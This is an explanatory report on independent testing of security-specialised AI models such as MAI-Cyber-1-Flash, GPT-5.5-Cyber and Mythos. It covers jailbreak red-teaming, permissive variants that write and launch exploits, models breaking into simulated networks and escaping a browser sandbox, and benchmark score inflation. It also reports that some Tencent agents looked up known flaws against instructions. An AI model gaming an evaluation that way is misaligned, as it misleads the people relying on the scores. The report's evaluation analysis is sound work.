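# Should vendors publish independent third-party testing before releasing security-specialised AI models?

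## What is a security-specialised AI model, and who can test one?

On 27 July 2026 Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, an AI model it had trained to find, rank and repair flaws in software. The company announced that a system built around the model had scored about 96% on a public security benchmark, and that an independent third party had assessed the model. Microsoft's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), describes that assessment in three sentences, without naming the assessor or linking to a report.

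A security-specialised model is an AI model trained, tuned or released mainly for cybersecurity work: finding and patching flaws in code, writing programs that exploit them, and taking apart malicious software. A model card, which some companies call a system card, is the vendor's document describing a model, its tests and its safeguards. Whether vendors should publish outsiders' tests of these models before release depends partly on the kind of model, because companies make "security-specialised" products in quite different ways.

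### Three kinds of security model

Microsoft built its security model by taking MAI-Code-1-Flash, a model for writing code, and training it further on security tasks in environments where real software was running. The resulting model is small and cheap to run, which matters to customers who want to scan millions of lines of code often. Microsoft also trained it to do defensive work such as patching and to avoid offensive work such as deploying malware.

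MAI-Cyber-1-Flash runs only inside a harness codenamed MDASH. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks its answers. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, report that MDASH has more than a hundred agents. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model, handles up to 90% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4, a larger model from OpenAI, handles the exceptionally hard ones. Microsoft (2026) had described the process in May: one model flags suspect code, another disputes the finding, a further stage merges reports of the same flaw, and a "prove" stage builds an input and runs it to see whether the program breaks.

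Nobody can download MAI-Cyber-1-Flash or rent it on its own. Microsoft chose a gated release, meaning one limited to customers the vendor has vetted, in this case selected MDASH customers who pass a review. A successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, will reach eligible customers from mid-December 2026, again only inside Microsoft's security products, according to TrustList's directory entry *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026).

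OpenAI started instead with a general model that refused too much. Its ordinary models have safeguards against misuse: refusal training, filters, monitoring and customer vetting. For example, a filter might flag a request for a working exploit. These safeguards also hinder defenders, whose requests often look just like an intruder's. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) therefore introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less and can also analyse compiled programs without their source code.

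Skill mattered even less in the next variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive and did not expect to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with two requests. In the first, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a script that checks for vulnerable versions. If OpenAI has vetted the user, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. In the second, the user asks to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5 declines even for a vetted user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and, in a local trial, breaks into the test service.

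In OpenAI's internal evaluation, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. A gap that wide presumably comes mostly from the standard model refusing requests.

Access to these variants is wider than access to Microsoft's but still restricted. In April OpenAI was opening its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Willison (2026) noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that individuals could verify their identity with a photo of a government ID. Most of those people got ordinary models with fewer refusals. GPT-5.4-Cyber itself went to the programme's highest tiers, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.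 GPT-5.5-Cyber went to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from 5 November, presents the newest model in the line, which is trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI now trains for skill as well as for permission, so its approach has started to resemble Microsoft's.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a general model that turned out to be very good at hacking. It is included here because of who received it and why. SecurityBrief UK's *Anthropic & OpenAI split on cyber AI release strategy* (2026) called it a cybersecurity-focused version of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, which describes how it was used better than how it was made. Anthropic limited access because of the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, according to South China Morning Post's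 *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The first users were partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) puts their number at about 150 organisations.

In June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that hand questions on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, was for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The US government soon restricted both, then allowed Mythos 5 to return first. On 27 June, Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that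 Fable 5 was still under a government order. Anthropic kept the pairing when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2 (TrustList, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

These differences affect what a tester has to examine. Microsoft's product combines a small model, a harness and a second, larger model, so testing only one part can give a misleading picture of the whole. With GPT-5.5-Cyber or Mythos 5, most of the skill comes from a general model that outsiders may already have tested. The new elements are the missing refusals and the customer vetting that has to make up for them.

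### Why the same skill serves attackers and defenders

To repair a flaw, a defender first has to find it and then show that it is real, usually by writing an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. An attacker takes the same two steps, but then breaks in instead of writing a patch. The React exploit in OpenAI's example is useful to a site owner checking whether a patch has worked, and equally useful to someone looking for sites that never installed the patch. Both could ask for it in the same words. OpenAI concludes that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, and it bases its whole vetting programme on that view.

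The overlap is most dangerous with a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. Mozilla received the reports and began fixing the flaws. A criminal group that ran the same search could have used them to develop attacks that no existing patch would stop.

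Who benefits therefore depends partly on speed, and finding flaws has become faster than fixing them. ProPublica reported that Mythos had found so many flaws that Microsoft was concentrating on those it considered most dangerous. In late June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the defenders' head start would begin to shrink within months.

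Gated release protects that head start only while nobody else has a comparable model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its vendor cannot vet users or take the model back. Edward Wu, who runs the security start-up Dropzone AI, told SecurityBrief UK in April that he expected open-weight models to catch up and give real attackers similar abilities.

### The model works, and releasing it is safe enough

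A vendor that releases a security-specialised model makes two claims that are easily confused. The first is that the model works, meaning that it finds real flaws at an acceptable cost and without too many false alarms. The second is that releasing it to the intended customers, with the planned safeguards, is safe enough. Microsoft's model card rightly covers these claims under separate headings, because evidence for one can be evidence against the other.

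MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored zero on one benchmark of exploit writing when run with a lightweight harness. That score suggests poor performance for a hacking tool, but it is also fairly good evidence of safety if the tester tried hard to get the model to write exploits. A half-hearted test therefore weakens the vendor's claims about performance while making the model look safer. To judge the safety claim, a reader needs to know how much effort the tester put into drawing out the model's most dangerous capabilities.

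The simplest kind of test is a capture-the-flag task, a staged hacking exercise that the solver completes by finding a hidden string, such as a secret phrase in a protected file on a deliberately weak web server. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, uses a set of these tasks graded from non-expert to expert. Since each task tests a narrow skill, the institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack of many steps. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a fake corporate network that takes 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

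A token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write during one test attempt. It is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so it would have looked less dangerous with a smaller budget.

Tests of skill don't show whether a model's safeguards hold, so testers also try to misuse it. Microsoft's internal red team (staff who attack their own company's product to find its weaknesses) built an automated system that drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations, which are attempts to talk a model past its refusals. The team also had security experts probe the model by hand. Even without misuse, a capable agent can do damage if it goes beyond the systems its user has permission to attack. This is why OpenAI emphasises scope in GPT-6 Cyber,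 and testers need a separate test of whether an agent stays within scope.

The two claims also matter to different people. A company buying a code scanner cares whether it works, and can try it on its own code and cancel if the results disappoint. A hospital running software that an intruder might want to attack depends on the safety claim, but it has no contract with the vendor and no way to check the claim.

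### Who can do the testing

When a vendor publishes results of tests that it ran or scored itself, that is self-reporting. Third-party evaluation is testing by a body outside the vendor, whether or not the vendor pays for it. Five sorts of tester are in the running:

- The vendor. It can test the model before anyone else, with the safeguards on or off. OpenAI's 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber is a self-reported figure.
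- A firm that the vendor pays. The result is a commissioned assessment, a familiar arrangement in the security industry. Microsoft's unnamed assessor may have worked this way; the company wrote that it had invited the assessor, and left out whether it had paid.
- A government institute, such as the one that tested Mythos Preview. Microsoft has also agreed to give government institutes access to models for testing, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.
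- An academic benchmark team. It writes the tasks and the scoring rules, and often leaves others to run them. CyberGym, the benchmark behind Microsoft's headline score, has more than 1,500 tasks from 188 software projects. A vendor that runs such a benchmark on its own model is still self-reporting, though on questions it did not set.
- An uninvited researcher, who gets hold of the model like any other user and publishes whatever turns up.

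Before release, every outsider on this list needs either the vendor's cooperation or a government's power to demand it. Once a model is on general sale, anyone with an account can test it, and the vendor has little say in what they look for. A gated release keeps most of those people out. Researchers could try to break the safeguards on Fable 5 as soon as it went on sale, but only those in approved organisations could test Mythos 5, and only approved MDASH customers can use MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. An open-weight release lets any researcher test the model, but the vendor cannot withdraw it if a researcher finds a problem.

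## What can a vendor's own test results leave out?

Most public knowledge of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash's performance comes from Microsoft, because so few people can use the model. In the launch post of 27 July, Suleyman and Gallot wrote that MDASH, using the new model, had scored 96% on CyberGym, 12 points above Anthropic's Mythos. Their chart showed the exact score, 95.95%, beside four rival models that scored between 83.2% and 85.6%. On 13 August Microsoft revised the post, removing the 12-point lead from the text and adding a note at the bottom with two lower scores for the same system.

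By then, Quartz (2026) and The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* had reported the 12-point lead. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Its First Cybersecurity AI Model* had reported that, by Microsoft's account, the model beat both Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol. These claims all come from Microsoft's own launch material.

### How CyberGym scores an attempt

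Wang, Shi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built *CyberGym* from 1,507 flaws in open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found the flaws by running programs on large numbers of semi-random inputs, and developers had since patched them. At Level 1, the setting that most companies report, an agent gets a description of one flaw and the source code from before the patch, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. For a video player, this might be a video file that makes it crash.

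A crash alone is weak evidence that an agent found the target flaw, because a large program has many flaws and the agent may have triggered a different one. CyberGym therefore tests each input on two versions of the program. An input passes if it crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. Wang and colleagues counted 759 inputs that crashed patched versions too. Some of those inputs led the team to 17 incomplete patches and 10 previously unknown flaws.

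When the test appeared, the best combinations of agent and model solved only about 20% of tasks, according to the original paper, *CyberGym* (2025). Less than a year later, Mythos Preview reached 83.1%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst.

CyberGym's Level 1 tasks give the agent a description of the flaw it is looking for, even though Suleyman and Gallot called the benchmark the gold standard for evaluating how systems find real vulnerabilities. Every task also contains a real flaw, so the score doesn't measure how often a system would raise false alarms on sound code, which is among the first things a customer scanning millions of lines would want to know.

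### One system, three scores

In the August note, Suleyman and Gallot explained that their 96% was an "any-crash" score, which counted any input that crashed the program, whichever flaw was responsible. They also gave the system's results on two stricter measures. The task counts below are each percentage multiplied by 1,507.

| Measure | What counts as a success | Score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
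| Any-crash | Some input crashes the program through any flaw | 95.95% | about 1,446 |
| Any-of | At least one input triggers the flaw in the task | 90.4% | about 1,362 |
| Final-submission | The single input that the system picks triggers the flaw in the task | 86.3% | about 1,301 |

Suppose a system is asked to trigger a specific flaw in a video player, and it builds two video files. One triggers that flaw, and the other crashes the player through an unrelated flaw. The system passes under any-crash scoring, which counts any crash, and under any-of scoring, which requires at least one file to trigger the specified flaw. Under final-submission scoring, it passes only if the file it submits triggers that flaw. If it had built only the unrelated file, it would pass under any-crash scoring and fail under the other two.

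In about 84 tasks, the system crashed the program without triggering the flaw it was looking for. Another 60 or so tasks no longer counted as solved when the system had to commit to one answer, though some of those may have been lost because Microsoft also filtered out borderline cases that CyberGym's checker might have wrongly accepted. On the strictest measure, the system failed 206 tasks, more than three times as many as the launch figure implied.

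The change in the benchmark's rules explains only part of the gap. Microsoft dates the final-submission rule to July, the month of the launch, and that rule accounts for the drop from 90.4% to 86.3%. The larger drop, from 95.95% to 90.4%, came from Microsoft's choice to count any crash. CyberGym's public page already required in May that an input not crash the patched version, so an any-crash score would not have met the older rule either.

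Under the new rule, an agent submits one final input, and a server runs a hidden check on both the unpatched and patched versions of the program, according to NSFOCUS, a security company that entered the benchmark. The check is probably hidden because an agent that can see how the patched version responds can keep adjusting its input until it passes. In a case from early July, Tencent (2026) first scored 85.1% with its Atuin system, then learned in discussion with the CyberGym team that part of the run had used server feedback in a way the rules did not allow. After Tencent removed the feedback, its score fell to 84.0%.

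### What remains of the 12-point lead

Microsoft compared its any-crash score with scores that rivals had almost certainly earned under the normal rule. Tech Jack Solutions, which checked published CyberGym scores against their primary sources, says Anthropic's result for Mythos Preview came from a run over all 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each. A leaderboard table in *Ranked First on CyberGym*, from TrendAI, another security company, lists the later Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5% in August. TrendAI describes the task as crashing the vulnerable program but not the patched version.

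It is less clear whether the rivals' scores correspond to any-of or final-submission, since a single attempt at a task can involve several candidate inputs. The lead over Mythos 5 is 6.6 points if they correspond to any-of and 2.5 points if they correspond to final-submission. The lead over the best of the four rivals in Microsoft's chart is 4.8 points or 0.7 points (about 11 tasks), respectively.

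Even that small lead is hard to interpret. Depthfirst found that some failures on CyberGym come from quirks of the test, such as a description that doesn't match the patch, and concluded that the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark. A gap of 11 tasks could easily be noise. Microsoft can still fairly write that its system outperforms Mythos on the leaderboard, the wording it adopted in August, but it can no longer claim a 12-point lead.

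Microsoft's choice of rivals also made its result look better. Its chart compared a system of more than a hundred agents with individual models. By August several other companies had built elaborate systems, and these did better. NSFOCUS reported 95.02%, or 1,432 tasks, with one final input per task. That nearly equals Microsoft's launch figure, though NSFOCUS used a much stricter measure. TrendAI's table lists its own system at 97.0%, one from Sangfor at 93.2% and MDASH at 91.0%. The MDASH figure matches neither of the lower scores that Microsoft published. TrendAI drew on a second site, BenchLM, as well as on CyberGym, so its table may mix dates or measures.

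The leaderboard is only partly the independent check that Microsoft's launch lacked. TrendAI's *CyberGymリーダーボードで首位*, the Japanese version of the same article, explains in a note that entrants evaluate themselves and submit their results, and that Berkeley did not run TrendAI's system. The 86.3% is therefore still self-reported, although the test has better rules.

A server can test whether an input works without any information about how the entrant produced it. Tencent told its agents not to look up known flaws online but did not cut off their internet access. It threw out and repeated 127 runs in which agents looked up flaws anyway, which it found by having AI models review the records of successful runs. Someone who saw only the final inputs would have had no reason to suspect the lookups.

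A model can also see the answers during training, because all the flaws are old and public. When Microsoft announced the successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, in November, it reported results on CyberGym-E2E, a newer benchmark from the same Berkeley group. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests whether models can write patches as well as find flaws. According to TrustList, Microsoft left out 92 of the 905 tasks, about one in ten, because they overlapped with its training data. Microsoft mentioned no such check for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in the July model card. Overlap could have entered at several stages, because the model is built on MAI-Code-1-Flash, which is built on MAI-Thinking-1, according to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026). Readers of the July material cannot tell whether the model had memorised any of the answers.

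### Whose score is it?

The CyberGym result belongs to MDASH, which used both MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4, but SecurityWeek's summary credited it to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. The distinction matters because the same model can score very differently in different systems. Tencent reached 84.0% with Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1, while Zhipu had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code, a general coding harness. Changing the harness added 15.3 points, or about 230 tasks, which is more than the lead Microsoft claimed over Mythos. TrendAI's system solved about 30% of its tasks without calling a language model, by mutating inputs that had worked on earlier flaws.

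Microsoft's figures don't show how much of the 96% is due to the new model. The launch post put the model's share at "up to 90%" of tasks. David Weston, Microsoft's vice president of AI security, put it at roughly 95% of the work, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026). In the model card, Microsoft wrote that it had replaced 80% of the existing models in MDASH. These figures count different things, so they could all be true. But MDASH sends the hardest work to GPT-5.4, and the hardest tasks decide the ranking because most strong entrants already solve more than 80% of the benchmark. The new model could therefore do 95% of the work and contribute little to the lead.

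The most useful comparison in the card is between MDASH before and after the change. Microsoft reports that the score rose from 88.4% to 95.95%, a gain of about 114 tasks, but doesn't state which measure produced the 88.4%. If it was scored under CyberGym's normal rule, the matching figure for the new system is probably 90.4%, and the gain shrinks to about 30 tasks. Separating the effects of the parts properly would take two more runs, one with GPT-5.4 in every role and one without it. The card includes neither run, nor any CyberGym score for the small model alone.

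Microsoft did test the model alone on other benchmarks, using a simple harness, and the results were much less impressive. It scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which involves exploiting real flaws in web applications, and 0.33 on a test of malware analysis. On the exploit-writing benchmark, *ExploitGym*, it scored zero in all three categories: kernel (the core of an operating system), userspace (ordinary programs) and browser. ExploitGym starts roughly where CyberGym stops, in that the agent receives an input that already triggers a flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit, one that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have.

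The zeros are more reassuring if the model was unable to write the exploits than if it refused to, because an attacker can sometimes talk a model out of refusing. Microsoft tested the release version, with its safety training built in, so either explanation is possible. Microsoft also warns in the card that the model may support higher scores inside MDASH, alongside other models, but gives no ExploitGym result for that combination. Its most impressive result is for the whole system, but the zeros are for the model alone, which customers cannot use separately.

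An outside tester can avoid some of this confusion by running every model in the same harness. Vals AI, for instance, uses a single simple harness and tests models on flaws newer than those in CyberGym. This makes comparisons between models fairer, though it would reveal little about MDASH.

### Half the cost of what?

Microsoft promised "world-class security at half the cost" in the headline of its launch post, and specified half the cost of "leading models" in the opening paragraph. Later in the post, Suleyman and Gallot compared the new system with Microsoft's own best MDASH configuration, which used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex. Quartz interpreted the claim in this narrower sense, but Microsoft kept the broader claim on its product page, offering "comparable performance at 50% of the cost of leading models".

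The narrower claim, a saving of half, is plausible if the model takes over most of the work from larger models, because it activates only 5 billion parameters at a time and should be cheap to run. But Microsoft published no cost per task, token count or total bill. Its launch post also doesn't compare the cost of running MDASH with that of running Mythos, so the broader claim has no visible support. TrendAI, by contrast, reported spending about $6,000 on AI fees for roughly 1,460 solved tasks, or about $4 each.

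According to TrustList, Microsoft gave more detail in November for MAI Cyber 2 Flash. It listed the token prices behind its comparison and explained that the figures are the cost of offline evaluation, which can differ from what a customer pays.

### The assessor nobody can name

Microsoft's model card has three sentences on the outside assessment. In them, Microsoft wrote that the assessment helped show whether outsiders could find risks its own staff had missed, and that it "identified no critical-severity findings".

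If that is accurate, at least one independent tester had access to the model. Still, nothing in the card contradicts the complaint that nobody independent had checked the 96% before launch, because Microsoft describes the assessment as a search for risks and failure modes and doesn't connect it to the benchmark scores.

A reader can reasonably believe that the assessment took place. Microsoft's card includes an address for requests under the European Union's AI Act, and the company would presumably take a serious legal risk by inventing an assessor in such a document. A reader can also infer that the assessor graded no finding as critical, on whatever scale it used.

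Microsoft's sentence reveals little else. It would fit an assessment that found nothing as well as one that found a dozen high-severity problems. Severity grades also come from testing products for specific flaws, and they are hard to apply to AI models. Two competent firms might disagree about whether a jailbreak is critical if it works only once in fifty tries but then produces working malware. Without the assessor's scale, readers can't tell how it would have graded such a jailbreak.

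The sentence could also describe either an afternoon of testing in a chat window or a month of testing with full tool access. Microsoft doesn't say how long the assessor had, whether the safeguards were on, or whether the assessor could try the model with GPT-5.4 inside MDASH, which is how customers will use it. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's account of Mythos Preview gives the number of steps in the simulated attack and the token budget, so a sceptical reader can work out where the test might have fallen short.

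### Microsoft's side

Microsoft deserves considerable credit for publishing three scores of zero and several mediocre ones that it could have left out. Without them, nobody outside the company would know how differently the model performs on its own. Microsoft also chose a gated release, so a mistake in its safety testing would have exposed far fewer people than in an open release. It corrected the CyberGym claim within 17 days and gave definitions clear enough for anyone to redo the comparison.

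There is also a reasonable argument for the any-crash measure. A company that runs MDASH on its own code wants to know about any flaw that crashes the program, including those nobody has described yet. The projects concerned would have wanted to know about the ten unknown flaws that Wang and colleagues found through off-target crashes. If Microsoft had labelled the score in July and left Mythos out of it, there would have been little to correct.

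The correction could have been more thorough. The revised post still opens with the claim that the system beats Mythos, Gemini and GPT, and the chart still shows 95.95% beside the rivals' scores. The explanation is near the bottom and doesn't mention the deleted 12-point claim. The date at the top changed from 27 July to 13 August, so a new reader could easily mistake the revised version for the original announcement.

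An outsider could easily have caught the error before launch, without using the model, by running the system's saved inputs against the patched programs and seeing the score fall. Microsoft did bring in an outsider before release, but apparently to look for dangers, and it published the comparison with Mythos unchecked.

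## What can outside testers measure?

There are no published numbers from Microsoft's unnamed assessor. Other outside testers have published many results, mostly about the general models that OpenAI and Anthropic use to make their security products. They have measured skill at attacking in great detail, usefulness to defenders in less detail, and the strength of safeguards in the least. The limited measurement of safeguards is a problem for security-specialised models, because a model that agrees to dangerous requests depends heavily on the controls around it.

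### Single attack skills

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests isolated skills with 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. It built the advanced ones with the security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The tasks include working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code, turning a memory error into a working exploit, attacking cryptography, and unpacking disguised malware.

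On the two harder levels, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives each model five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, it reported success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

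These percentages all fit 21 expert tasks with five attempts each. If that is the right count, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by three successes out of 105, a gap that AISI said was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 20 successes, which is harder to attribute to chance.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of expert tasks in an average single attempt and 90.5% at least once in five attempts. The single-attempt figure is a little below the one in AISI's own comparison, presumably because the runs differed. That figure is more relevant to a company that wants a dependable tool, while the five-attempt figure is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying until something works.

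AISI also translates success rates into human working time. It estimates how long each task would take an expert, using timed trials with people for over a third of the tasks and experts' guesses for the rest. It then calculates the length of task that a model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, that length was about 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

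Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trends and came close to the limit of what the test can measure. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Even with the small token budget, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time. Capture-the-flag tasks no longer separate the strongest models from each other, but they are still useful for checking whether a small model like MAI-Cyber-1-Flash lacks a particular skill.

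AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GPT-5.5 before release. According to OpenAI, CAISI found that the model outperformed earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag tasks and on a benchmark for finding flaws. But when CAISI's specialists probed the model by hand, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. This may be because automated tests measure how well a model works alone, while a specialist who supplies ideas can get good results from an older model too.

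### Attacks of many steps

The Last Ones, AISI's cyber range modelled on a corporate network, has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without login details and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI chose weaknesses that are common in real companies, such as unpatched software, insecure settings and reused passwords.

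Mythos Preview finished the range in three of its ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The step count matters because a model that reliably completes 22 steps and then gets stuck would fail a pass-or-fail test but could still save a skilled attacker most of a day's work.

The institute's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI therefore warned that the failure was weak evidence about the model's ability to attack such equipment. GPT-5.5 also got stuck in the office network.

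A few weeks later AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in training but with the same product name. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Anthropic had also given this checkpoint to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Anyone relying on the April report would have believed that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, while some organisations already had a version that could.

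Published results for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones also vary. OpenAI's system card gives one success in ten attempts, The Decoder's report on AISI's findings gives two, and AISI's later article gives three. The differences may come from separate rounds of testing. With only ten attempts, all three scores are consistent with the same underlying ability.

Neither range had active defenders or penalised a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access. AISI said it would build better-defended ranges next.

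### A network with no planted way in

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. AISI had planted a path for the model to find in its earlier ranges, but it reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it planted none in this one.

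The network had three separate Windows account systems, for the company's offices, its administrators and its researchers. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on each machine that watches for attacks (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models started from an outside computer without any login details. AISI told them only their goal, which was to recover the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password in the research system. This would give them control of that system's Windows machines.

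| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models ran experiments to determine how the protected services behaved, combined information from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

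The range was easier than AISI had intended in some respects. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, including one that makes login secrets harder to steal. The systems also lacked the latest patches, and nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alarms. Zero Energy had none of the cloud services, real users or old equipment that most organisations have.

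AISI noted that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could also have improved the results. The scores are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against a real company. The comparison between models is more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through, even though it presumably had the same faulty router to exploit.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results are closer to what a vetted customer could do with a permissive variant than to what an ordinary customer could do. This makes such tests especially important for security-specialised models. Outsiders need the vendor's help to run them, because only the vendor can supply a version without the safeguards.

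According to Constantin, AISI spent four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, finishing on 13 November 2026. OpenAI released the model within about a week, but AISI did not publish its results until 1 December.

### Real software

A tester who builds a range decides what kinds of weakness it contains, or at least what software it runs and how. Irregular, which helped AISI with its advanced tasks, takes a more direct approach in its FrontierCyber benchmark, whose 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model gets a goal that the tester can verify, such as running code on a machine without permission, but no hint about how to achieve it. Some challenges require a zero-day, while others can be solved using a known flaw in a realistic set-up.

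In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the firm reports that the model solved 86 challenges, or 38%, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty ratings predicted the models' results poorly below the Elite level. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, but this is limited reassurance because human experts seem to have trouble guessing which real targets will resist a model, and seven challenges is a very small sample.

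The successes are more convincing than a score on old flaws, like CyberGym's, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. GPT-6 Astra discovered one in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran commands with the database server's privileges. Irregular reproduced it on several versions, including the newest. On an up-to-date phone, the model found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. The model also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites, although Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such a break-in. Irregular withheld the technical details while it reported the flaws to the makers.

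Failures are harder to interpret. In a capture-the-flag task, the author knows that a solution exists. When a model fails to break into a real product, it may have missed a flaw, or the product may have had no flaw that would have let it in. So nobody knows the highest possible score on FrontierCyber.

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's own staff did see one. They gave the model a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, with experts supervising but forbidden to offer ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the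 kernel's defences within 12 hours.

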